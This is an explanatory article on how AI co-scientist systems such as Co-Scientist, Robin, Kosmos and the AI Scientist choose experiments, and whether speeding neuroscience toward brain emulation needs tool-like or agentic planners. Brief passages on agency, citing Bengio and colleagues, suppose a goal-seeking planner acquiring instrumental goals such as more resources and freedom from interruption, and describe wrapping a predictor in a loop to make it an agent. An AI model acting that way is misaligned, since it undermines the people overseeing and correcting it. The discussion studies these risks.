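# AI co-scientist systems and the autonomy needed to plan neuroscience experiments

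## What does it mean for a tool, rather than an agent, to choose the next experiment?

An AI co-scientist system is software, usually several cooperating language-model agents, that proposes hypotheses and experiments for a research goal that people set. It is one kind of experiment planner, a category that ranges from a statistical formula that picks the next stimulus to a program that drafts a year of laboratory work. Neuroscience is an awkward field for such planners because its experiments are slow, many destroy the tissue under study, and most reach only a small part of a brain at a time. Some people still want AI to speed up neuroscience enormously because they hope for whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. What choosing an experiment involves determines whether they could get that speed from an AI that scientists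 merely consult or would need one that pursues research goals for months.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know why neurons in the auditory cortex of mice respond more and more weakly when the same tone repeats. It has the resources to do only one of three things. It could use optogenetics to silence one of several types of inhibitory cell in the cortex while the tone plays. In optogenetics, researchers make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with light. The laboratory could instead record from the thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex, to see whether the signal has already weakened before it arrives. Or it could breed a new line of mice that carries the light-sensitive protein in a rarer cell type, which no existing line lets researchers control.

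There is a fair case for recording first, because silencing cells in the cortex would explain little if the signal turns out to weaken in the thalamus. The new mouse line is harder to judge because it yields no data for months and is valuable only for the experiments it makes possible afterwards. A planner that compares the options only by what each would reveal on its own will never pick the line, however valuable those later experiments would be.

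### Four levels of choice

The laboratory is choosing an experiment from a list. A narrower choice is a setting within an experiment, such as the brightness of the laser or when the light comes on. A broader choice is the question itself. Somebody decided to study the fading response rather than, for example, how a mouse learns that a tone predicts food. The broadest choice is a research programme lasting months to years, which fixes the order of the questions, the animal lines and instruments to build for them, and when to give up. Each level supplies the options for the one below it. The levels overlap, because the new mouse line is on the list of experiments but nobody can judge its value without a programme in mind.

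The closest published scale comes from Ross King, one of the builders of Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own yeast-genetics experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines six levels of scientific autonomy, from level 0, where software performs only the calculations that people request, to level 5, where a system identifies important problems and carries out extended programmes by itself. The levels measure how much people intervene, not how consequential the system's choice is. A system that drafts a five-year programme for a committee to accept or reject makes a very wide choice but is still at about level 2. One that tunes its own experiments overnight, within a question that people set, reaches level 3. The table shows roughly where the four levels of choice fall on King's scale.

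| Level of choice | In the hearing laboratory | King's level if people decide whether to act | King's level if the system acts on its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting within an experiment | Laser brightness, pitch of the tone | 1 | 3 |
| An experiment from a list | Silence cells, record from the thalamus or breed a new line | 2 | 3 |
| A question to study | Why the response fades | 2 | 4 |
| A research programme | Several years of work on how the brain filters sound | 2 | 4, or 5 if it also picks the field |

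The same software can fit either of the last two columns. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) describes SAGA, a discovery system with three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists accept or revise each new objective the system proposes. In semi-pilot mode, they review only its analysis of the results, and in autopilot mode, nobody intervenes. All three modes include the module that proposes objectives, but they differ in who has to agree before the system acts on a proposed objective.

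### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI-safety organisation, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. His example was Google Maps, which plots and displays a route but does not drive the car. In the passage reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he also writes that it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. Google Maps does select one route from many, so selection alone cannot separate an agent from a tool.

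A tool-like system answers a bounded request and leaves people to set the goal and decide whether to act. An agent chooses and takes a series of actions to reach a goal. In the hearing laboratory, a program that ranks the three options, gives its reasons and stops is tool-like, even if its ranking is better than any neuroscientist's. It would be an agent if it were told to find out why the response fades and then booked the microscope, read the results and ordered the next mice.

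*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a scripted liquid-handling robot, which carries out experiments that a person selects, with an optimisation program, which selects experiments for a person to carry out. The paper therefore assesses the connected system, including the people, so that a platform's label does not hide who is responsible for the objective or for confirming the result.

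King uses "tool" more loosely. He writes that any break in the loop from knowledge to hypothesis to experiment and back returns a system "to the status of a tool". By this definition, a system that had pursued one aim for a year, with its own memory and access to the laboratory's email, would still be a tool if a technician did the pipetting. The definition may be a fair way to measure progress in automating science, but it is little help in assessing risk, which King wants people to report separately from autonomy.

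### What agency consists of

Most real planners fall somewhere between a pure tool and a full agent, so it helps to break agency into parts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest published account, dividing agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take in the world. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to pursue them. Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, and that removing any one would block most routes to losing control of it. They support this claim by argument rather than measurement, and their own design restricts two pillars at once as a hedge.

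The account needs finer divisions for an experiment planner, but the concept of affordances applies directly. A planner's affordances can range from printing a recommendation, through running code and ordering reagents, to moving a needle in a living brain. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A planner that only prints text can still affect the world through the people who read it. If the laboratory follows every recommendation without checking, the planner has nearly the same influence as one with robot arms.

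One of two aspects of goal-directedness is what the goal refers to. A planner might score each experiment by how much it would reduce a model's uncertainty about the fading response, which does not favour the thalamus over the cortex as the answer. Another planner might aim at a state of the world, such as a published explanation by next spring or a working emulation. Bengio and colleagues say that a system has a goal if it prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. On their account, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to assign accurate probabilities has no goal, but it acquires a preference if its designers give one class double weight.

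This distinction becomes less clear when the system can do more. A model's uncertainty is a fact about the world, and a system that acted for months to reduce it would do better with more microscope time, more animals and no interruptions. Bengio and colleagues expect a sufficiently intelligent goal-seeking system to acquire instrumental goals like these, which help it achieve another goal, almost regardless of what its original goal was. A harmless-sounding target such as "reduce uncertainty" is therefore much less reassuring in a system that runs the laboratory than in a program that ranks three options and stops.

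The other component is persistence between requests. A good planner needs the results of past experiments, but a database can hold those, or a person can supply them each time. By contrast, a system that retains an intention can keep pursuing it without anyone restating it. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state because the system has to keep track of which outcome it favours in order to pursue it.

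Horizon is not one of the three pillars, although Bengio and colleagues do list a short planning horizon among the ways to limit an agent, since it restricts the complex plans that the agent can form. The term means how far ahead, in steps or in time, a system plans or works without a person stepping in. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, gives a compact description of an automated research assistant:

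$$\{a_0, \ldots, a_T\} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid G, \mathcal{T}_{\text{tools}})$$

Here $G$ is the goal, which the scientist sets, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{tools}}$ is the set of available tools, and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule by which the system picks its actions $a_0$ to $a_T$. After the last action, control returns to the scientist, so a larger $T$ means a longer stretch without supervision. Planning far ahead is separate from running unattended. For example, a program could work out a two-year schedule of breeding and recording in a minute, print it and stop. The new mouse line needs planning that far ahead, but it does not obviously need a system that runs unattended for long.

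People can also build a system with these properties from parts that lack them. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn a non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding back the observations. The system itself need not change, because the loop around it supplies the affordances and the persistence. In the same paper they propose Scientist AI, a predictor without goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since given a formal safety argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they also acknowledge that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. Whether an experiment planner is a tool therefore depends on the laboratory's procedures as well as on the software.

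Intelligence is the one pillar a useful planner must have, but it can be narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality, the range of roles and tasks in which an agent works well, as a separate dimension from the complexity of the goals it can handle. A planner could know the auditory cortex in depth and nothing about persuading people or breaking into computers. How much this narrowness helps depends on the level of choice. Setting a laser takes hardly any general knowledge, whereas a sensible five-year programme has to account for budgets, breeding times and what other laboratories are likely to publish.

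### What there is to measure

Such a planner would request a few kinds of data. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Schons (2026) explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers make one from dead tissue by slicing the brain into very thin sections, imaging each with an electron microscope, reconstructing the neurons by computer and correcting the errors. They have mapped all 140,000 neurons in the fruit fly. A connectome does not show how the neurons fire, which scientists have to record from living animals. Implanted electrodes usually pick up at most about 1,000 neurons at a time, and microscopes that detect glowing proteins in active cells reach about a million, in a patch a few millimetres wide. A mouse has 70 million neurons. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300, the best recordings cover half of them for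 a few minutes.

A perturbation deliberately changes the nervous system, for example by silencing a neuron, to see what follows, while recording alone leaves its activity undisturbed. In the hearing laboratory, a recording could show that the thalamus and the cortex weaken together, but not that weakening in one causes weakening in the other. Silencing a cell type could show this if the experiment has proper controls, which Xu and colleagues require before they count an intervention as evidence about causes. Schons considers recordings that include targeted activation and inhibition of neurons better for fitting brain models than observation alone. Perturbations also greatly increase the number of possible experiments, because a planner must choose which cells to disturb, how strongly and in what combination.

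A digital twin can take over some of the trial and error. It is a model, fitted to recordings from a brain, that predicts the brain's responses to new stimuli. The laboratory could test thousands of tone sequences on the twin and play only the most informative ones to the mouse. The twin's predictions about perturbations are less trustworthy, because recordings of an undisturbed cortex may contain little information about how it behaves with one cell type switched off. A twin is also less complete than an emulation, since it can predict responses without copying the wiring that produces them. Schons would require an emulation to include the wiring, certain non-neuronal cells, modulatory systems such as hormones, and the changes in connections that come with activity. No existing model has all of these.

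### Why brain emulation raises the question

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that brain emulation could arrive before other kinds of human-level AI and be safer, because an emulated person would start out with human values and ways of thinking. Schons, who led a large report on brain emulation, began his research because he thought AI models might act more in line with our values if people could transfer thought and behaviour from brains into them. He is now less certain, given how fast AI is advancing. His optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he expects it to be a generic brain built from many individuals' data, without any one person's memories. For emulation to come first, neuroscience would have to progress much faster, and AI is the obvious way to speed it up.

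If the AI that speeds up neuroscience must itself be a capable agent working over long horizons, its builders will face the danger that emulation was supposed to avoid, and they will face it before any emulation exists to help. If a tool-like planner is enough, this problem mostly goes away. Software could also make the narrow choices while people make the broad ones, which would slow the work by however long the people take. People disagree about how much time AI could save. Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of dependent steps, many of them limited by the speed of chemistry and tissue handling. If he is right, better planning of any kind will save less time than its enthusiasts expect, and there is less reason to accept an agent's risks to get it.

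## How do AI co-scientist systems decide what to test?

Several working systems already divide these choices between software and people, each in a different way. Google's Co-Scientist is the best documented. Its agents, which all use the company's Gemini language model, propose and rank hypotheses, and people decide which ones to test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2026) describes the system's method and laboratory results.

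### From a research goal to a ranked list

A run starts when a scientist writes a goal in ordinary language. The hearing laboratory might ask why the response to a repeated tone fades, and add that it can use only the mouse lines it already owns. The scientist can attach hundreds of papers as background. The system uses all this to identify the constraints and the criteria for judging ideas. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe to pursue.

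A Supervisor agent then breaks the work into tasks and divides computing time among six kinds of specialised agent, which are the same model with different instructions. The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first rejects obviously flawed or familiar ideas in a quick review without a literature search. It then gives the remaining hypotheses a full review with web search, and it can also break a hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately.

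The Ranking agent compares the surviving hypotheses in a tournament, and the Proximity agent groups similar ones so that they tend to be matched against each other. The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining, simplifying or extending the winners. It keeps the originals, so a flawed revision still has to compete with the version it came from. The Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. The system improves during a run only through these longer instructions, because the underlying model does not change.

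The Supervisor tracks which methods, such as generating new ideas or reworking existing ones, produce good hypotheses, and shifts effort to the more productive methods. It also decides when to end the run. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses rather than inventing them. At the end, the scientist receives a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview that suggests research directions, with specific experiments for each.

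The Supervisor takes many actions towards a goal and has a memory that lasts through the run, so it is an agent by the definitions above. But its affordances are limited to searching the web, consulting databases and calling specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It cannot order a reagent, and to the laboratory a run looks like a long answer to one request. Gottweis and colleagues have still kept the full source code private, partly because of the safety implications of letting such a system act unmonitored.

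### What the tournament measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player gains points by winning, and gains more by beating a stronger opponent. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A and its new rating after a match are:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and $K$ sets how far a single match can move a rating. Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1200. Suppose the hearing laboratory's run produces a new hypothesis that the signal weakens in the thalamus, and it is matched against an established one, rated 1400, that inhibitory cells in the cortex are responsible. The new hypothesis has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{0.5})$, or about 0.24. If $K$ is 32 (a common value in chess), a win raises its rating by $32 \times 0.76$, or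 about 24 points, to 1224 and lowers the other's to 1376. A loss would lower its rating by only about 8 points.

Gemini judges each match by comparing the two hypotheses, after a simulated debate if they rank highly. No experiment is involved. A hypothesis's rating therefore reflects how often Gemini preferred it to its rivals, adjusted for how strong those rivals were. The rating is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and one hypothesis will come out on top even if all of them are wrong.

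The main evidence that more computing produces better ideas is that, across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones. Gottweis and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau. They point out that the system does not directly optimise the rating, but its Evolution agent works from hypotheses that have already won, and its Meta-review agent passes on recurring patterns in winning and losing arguments. Ratings would therefore rise whether later hypotheses were better science or just more likely to win with Gemini as the judge.

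Tests with known answers give some idea of how good the judging is. Gottweis and colleagues ran the Reflection agent on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and measured the chance that it scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The agent reached 0.643 without web search and 0.651 with it, which is only modestly better than chance. It recognised old ideas much more reliably. When it reviewed ideas that other people had already published, searching the web cut its average novelty score from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38. These tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long overtaken, and the same framework can run on those.

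Co-Scientist only modestly impressed human experts. For 11 research goals, the specialists who had written the goals ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models, without knowing which system had produced which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but ranks from 1 to 4 average 2.5, so this is a small lead on a small sample. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say that firm conclusions need larger studies.

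Another problem with using such a list to plan experiments is that none of the default criteria measures how much a result would narrow down the possible explanations. Recording from the thalamus would score badly for novelty because it is an obvious idea, but the hearing laboratory should probably do it first. A scientist could add informativeness to the criteria, and the agents might well consider it in their debates, but they would still be arguing about it in words rather than calculating it.

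Co-Scientist also relies on open-access papers and has access to few negative results. This seriously limits its ability to plan, because experiments that other laboratories tried and abandoned without publishing appear untested.

### What happened in the laboratory

The most detailed trial concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to find new uses for existing drugs, choosing from a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types. Oncologists picked five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia to test on cancer cells in a dish. Three (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the cells' viability. This is a respectable hit rate, but the experiment had no comparison group of low-ranked drugs or of drugs that oncologists had picked unaided, so it cannot show how much the ranking contributed.

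These candidates already had some supporting evidence. Doctors had tried binimetinib in patients with relapsed leukaemia, with limited success, and Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment instead. In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to propose drugs with no previous evidence that they worked against this leukaemia. Experts again chose which three drugs to test, so when Gottweis and colleagues describe this stage as free of human oversight, that applies only to proposing the drugs. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect, but KIRA6 looked more promising.

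| Cells | KIRA6 concentration that halves growth (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |
| TK6 (control cells without leukaemia) | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues stress the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells, which is a real lead for that subtype. However, the drug harmed the control cells at doses too low to stop the HL-60 and MOLM-13 cancer cells.

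They also tested seven combinations of two or three drugs. In MOLM-13 cells, most combinations were synergistic, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other. The earlier preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, February 2025), listed only single drugs among its leukaemia results.

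Co-Scientist proposed drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring that follows long-term liver damage. The targets were proteins that affect which genes a cell uses. Experts tested drugs against the three top-ranked targets on organoids, which are small, lab-grown clusters of human liver cells. Drugs against two of the targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

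The trial on antibiotic resistance differed in that researchers at Imperial College London already knew the answer but had not yet published it. They had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry resistance genes, spread between many species of bacteria. Within two days of their putting the question to Co-Scientist, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed: the DNA travels in a protein shell that can attach to the tails of many different viruses, and the tail determines which bacteria it can enter.

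The popular summary that Co-Scientist compressed a decade of work into two days, repeated in *In Defense of (Human-led) Science* (Shah, 2026), is unfair to the human researchers. Their decade included the experiments that proved the hypothesis, while Co-Scientist only proposed it. They had also found a question that was worth asking and had a discoverable answer, which is a large part of the work. Still, this is the most persuasive of the three as a test of whether the system can produce a good hypothesis that nobody has published, because the answer could not have been in its sources.

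The human effort was small. For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours reviewing the results. But a poor choice of test does little harm in drug screening, because the tests are quick and seldom depend on first building something that takes months. None of these trials included a choice like the hearing laboratory's new mouse line.

### Robin: results feed the next round

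Co-Scientist's leukaemia run ended with a list, and people had to interpret the experiments that followed. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also interprets experimental results. In *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2026) present Robin as the first system to automate both hypothesis generation and data analysis in experimental biology. Their paper appeared in Nature in the same week as Google's.

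Robin coordinates several more specialised agents. Among FutureHouse's agents, Crow, Falcon and Owl search and summarise literature, and Finch analyses data (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*). In a typical cycle, the literature agents supply the background for a hypothesis and an experiment to test it. People carry out the experiment, Finch analyses the raw results, and Robin uses the analysis to revise its hypotheses and propose what to do next. Because different reasonable choices in analysis can lead to different answers from the same data, the system runs several independent analyses and looks for a consensus (Scripps AI Enablement, *Robin (FutureHouse)*).

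FutureHouse gave Robin the problem of dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye, to engulf and clear more debris from the light receptors. It then suggested drugs that might do this, and these hypotheses went to the laboratory for testing (Ghareeb, 2026, *Robin*). Ripasudil, which doctors already use for other purposes, worked in cells. So did KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse (2025) reported that nobody had used KL001 in humans or suggested it for this disease.

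Robin also proposed sequencing the RNA in treated cells to find out which genes had become more or less active. Its analysis identified higher activity in ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export cholesterol, as a possible mechanism and a new drug target. Here the system chose an experiment based on the result of an earlier one. The choice took much less foresight than deciding to breed the new mouse line, because asking how a drug works is a natural next step once it has worked.

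Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts who worked on the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions, which is encouraging evidence that its analyses can be trusted. The medical finding is more tentative because it comes from cells, not patients. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse said it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to the startling move with which the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion. The team also thinks people would have found it very hard to reach the idea without Robin. Some readers replied that the idea was obvious in retrospect, and there is no good way to settle the disagreement after the event.

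### Kosmos: twelve hours on one dataset

Kosmos works for longer without a person but has less freedom to act. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading papers and forming hypotheses, but it cannot collect new data. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues built the system at Edison Scientific, which shares several researchers with FutureHouse, and described it in *Kosmos* (2025).

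Earlier systems tended to lose coherence after a limited number of actions. Mitchener and colleagues address this in their system, Kosmos, with a "world model", a structured record of what all the agents have found so far. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten analyses and literature searches in parallel and adds summaries of the results to the record. It then uses the record to choose the tasks for the next cycle, and stops when it judges the objective complete. An average run involves 166 data analyses, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports links to the code or the paper that supports it.

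Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one, without showing them the supporting code or citations. The scientists judged 79.4% to be accurate. The overall figure hides a large difference between types of statement:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
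| Interpretation that combines the two | 57.9% |

The last row matters most for planning, because a planner chooses its next experiment based on its interpretation of the results, but it is also the least certain. The percentages imply that only 19 of the statements were interpretations and that 11 of those were accurate, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. In a long run, one wrong interpretation can also misdirect later cycles. Traceable reports make such an error easier to find if someone checks them.

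Claims about how much time Kosmos saves need more caution. Seven academic groups estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues separately estimated about four months, allowing 15 minutes for every paper and two hours for every analysis. But a scientist would not read 1,500 papers to answer one question, so this calculation measures how much work the software did, not how much a person would have needed to do. The groups also reported that the number of valuable findings kept rising up to the twentieth cycle. If a blinded test confirms this, it would be good evidence that longer runs are worthwhile.

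One Kosmos run used neuroscience data that Edison's collaborators had not yet published. They had activated neurons that control body temperature in mice, which sent the animals into a cold, torpor-like state that protects the brain from injury. They activated the same neurons in a second group, which stayed warm, but not in a control group. They then measured the small molecules in the brains of all 17 mice. Kosmos received these measurements and was asked to explain how the brain was protected. It concluded that the cold brains were saving energy by recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. The researchers had independently reached the same conclusion.

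The two analyses agreed almost perfectly on how much the main molecules had changed, but both started from the same numbers, so this mostly shows that Kosmos calculated correctly. Kosmos also tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were also making new nucleotides. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this, because they recorded the amount of each molecule at one moment, not how fast it was being made. A good experiment planner would have asked for measurements over time before drawing a conclusion. Kosmos could only do more analysis and reading, and it drew a conclusion without those measurements.

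In another run, Kosmos used connectome data from several species to reproduce an existing finding that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, in which most neurons have a modest number and a few have very many. A further run identified what Mitchener and colleagues consider a new and clinically relevant mechanism of ageing in neurons. These results suggest that such a system could get more out of data that neuroscientists have already collected, which would be useful for emulation, but they are weaker evidence that it can decide what data to collect next.

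### The AI Scientist: when every experiment is code

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist for machine-learning research, where an experiment is a program. The system proposes an idea, writes and runs code to test it, analyses the results and writes a paper, which it can also review. Shah puts the cost at about fifteen dollars. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a study of the pitfalls of such systems, reports that the first version of the AI Scientist automates every stage from hypothesis to peer review, while Robin fully automates only hypothesis generation.

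The AI Scientist also has the best-known result in human peer review. In 2025, with the organisers' consent, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. However, people had picked the three papers from a larger set, and workshops accept papers more readily than the main conference does.

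Unlike Kosmos, the AI Scientist creates new data, and it does so without waiting for a person. It can work this way because a failed experiment uses only a little computing time, so it can choose badly and try again. A neuroscience laboratory that chooses badly may lose an animal, a slice of tissue or six months, so success in machine learning is weak evidence that a system would choose well in neuroscience.

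### Who decides what

Nature published the Co-Scientist and Robin papers alongside an editorial titled "Why AI cannot do good science without humans". According to Nature Asia's press release for the two papers, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams say they designed their systems to work with researchers, with a scientist always in the loop. The scientist's role differs a good deal between systems, however. In Co-Scientist's trials, people chose the question beforehand and the experiments afterwards. With Robin, they named a disease and did the laboratory work. A scientist can leave Kosmos running overnight and read its reports in the morning.

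None of the systems has chosen a research programme. Co-Scientist has gone as far as choosing an experiment from a list, although its closing overview also suggests questions for people to consider. Robin went somewhat further by deciding which process in the eye to target. Kosmos picks its own questions within one dataset, and the AI Scientist picks them within an area of machine learning. Both also act on their choices, but only by running code, which can affect much less than directing laboratory equipment can.

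| Decision | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos | AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Scientists | Scientists, who named the disease | A scientist, who also supplied the data | People, who chose the research area |
| Who proposed what to test? | The system; scientists could add ideas | The system | The system | The system |
| Who selected? | Experts, from a ranked list | The system picked candidates; people decided what to run | The system | The system |
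| Who ran the experiment? | People | People | The system, by analysing existing data | The system, by running code |
| Who decided to continue? | The Supervisor during a run; people after it | People, with follow-ups that the system proposed | The system, until it judged the objective complete | The system, until it had a paper |
| Over what horizon? | Two days in the bacterial trial | One experiment at a time, then a follow-up | Up to 12 hours | One paper |
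| Widest level of choice | An experiment from a list | A question within one disease | A question within one dataset | A question within one research area |

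## When can a formula choose the next measurement?

Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses without calculating how much a result would narrow down the possible explanations. Dennis Lindley gave statisticians a way to measure this in 1956, when he defined the amount of information in an experiment and proposed a simple rule for using it. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) restates the rule as repeatedly choosing the experiment with the greatest expected gain in information until the total gain reaches an amount fixed in advance. Rules of this kind are still the most common way to find informative measurements, because they are simple to program and quick to compute. They work very well for some of a neuroscience laboratory's choices and badly for others, and existing theorems help considerably in distinguishing the two.

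### Expected information gain

Let $\Theta$ be the unknown answer to the laboratory's question, $\theta$ one possible answer, and $p(\theta)$ the probability that the laboratory gives to that answer before the experiment. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is:

$$H(\Theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

The unit is the bit. A question with two equally likely answers carries 1 bit of uncertainty, one with four carries 2 bits, and a settled question carries none. The expected information gain of an experiment $d$ is the average amount of uncertainty that it would remove:

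$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H(\Theta) - \sum_y p(y\mid d)\,H(\Theta\mid y,d)$$

Here $y$ is a possible result, $p(y\mid d)$ is the chance of seeing it, and $H(\Theta\mid y,d)$ is the uncertainty that would remain afterwards. The sum averages over all possible results because nobody knows yet which one will occur.

The numbers in this example from the hearing laboratory are invented. Suppose the researchers think the response is equally likely to fade in the thalamus or the cortex. If it fades in the cortex, any of four types of inhibitory cell could be responsible, each equally likely. Suppose also that recording from the thalamus correctly identifies the region 90% of the time, and that silencing one cell type shows for certain whether that type is the cause.

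The researchers start with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is thalamus or cortex. Either result of the recording would leave them 90% sure, which would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty and leave 0.47. Silencing one cell type has a one-in-eight chance of settling the question. Otherwise it would leave the odds close to even, so on average it would remove only 0.14 bits.

| Option | Gain on "thalamus or cortex?" | Gain on "which of the five causes?" |
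|---|---|---|
| Record from the thalamus | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Silence one cell type | 0.14 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Breed the new mouse line | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the researchers ask which of the five causes is the right one, the order of the first two options reverses by a small margin, even though the mice and the equipment are the same. The formula can compare experiments only for a question that somebody has already written down.

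One-step selection, which picks the experiment with the highest expected gain now, is therefore a clear case of a tool-like planner. It only has to keep the updated probabilities between requests, and these fit in a spreadsheet.

The method works best for the narrowest choices. For example, if the laboratory wants to find the pitch to which a neuron responds most strongly, a program can update its estimate after every tone, calculate which tone would be most informative next, and play it. A person could hardly take part in this closed loop, because the next tone is due within a second or so. A poorly chosen tone also does almost no harm.

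Some theory supports one-step rules for this sort of estimation. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (2024) considers rules based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a numerical quantity such as the preferred pitch. Such rules might keep repeating one type of measurement and never make another that the estimate requires. The analysis finds that rules using the inverse of the Fisher information avoid this because they automatically explore the necessary experiments.

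### Where one step is not enough

One-step selection can also miss the answer completely, as a small example shows. Suppose two features, X and Y, are independent and each is present half the time. Let Z be 1 if exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The goal is to find Z, which starts with 1 bit of uncertainty.

Measuring X alone gives no information about Z, because whether or not X is present, Z still depends entirely on Y, which is equally likely to be present or absent. Measuring Y alone gives no information for the same reason. Measuring both determines Z and gives the full bit. A third option is to measure Z directly with a poor test that is right only 60% of the time and makes independent errors on each repeat. Using it once gives 0.029 bits.

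| Two measurements | Gain from the first | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy test, then noisy test | 0.029 bits | 0.057 bits |
| X, then noisy test | 0 bits | 0.029 bits |
| X, then Y | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A one-step planner runs the noisy test because 0.029 is greater than 0. The result doesn't make either X or Y informative on its own, so the planner chooses the noisy test again. It will never measure X or Y, however many measurements it is allowed. Reaching 99% confidence with noisy tests alone takes about 60 measurements on average, whereas measuring both X and Y gives certainty in two.

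A planner with lookahead values the first measurement for the series that it begins. For a series of two, the value of starting with $d_1$ is:

$$V(d_1) = \mathrm{EIG}(d_1) + \sum_{y_1} p(y_1\mid d_1)\,\max_{d_2}\,\mathrm{EIG}(d_2\mid y_1)$$

The second term is the gain from the best follow-up $d_2$, averaged over the possible results $y_1$ of the first measurement. For X, the two terms add up to $0 + 1 = 1$ bit. For the noisy test, they add up to about $0.029 + 0.028 = 0.057$ bits, so the planner starts with X.

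The difficulty is the amount of computing. With 100 possible experiments and two possible results for each, looking two steps ahead means evaluating 20,000 combinations, and looking five steps ahead means evaluating 160 billion. Golovin, Krause and Ray point out in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Even getting reliably close to the best policy is hard.

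The disadvantage of looking only one step ahead also grows with the size of the problem. Golovin and colleagues construct a family of cases that work like X and Y on a larger scale. Suppose there are 1,024 possible answers, numbered in binary, and each comes in two versions. Ten tests each read one binary digit of the answer, but in one of the versions every reading is inverted. Until the researcher knows the version, no single reading gives any information about the answer. An eleventh test reveals the version, which is also uninformative by itself. There are also slow tests that check one answer at a time.

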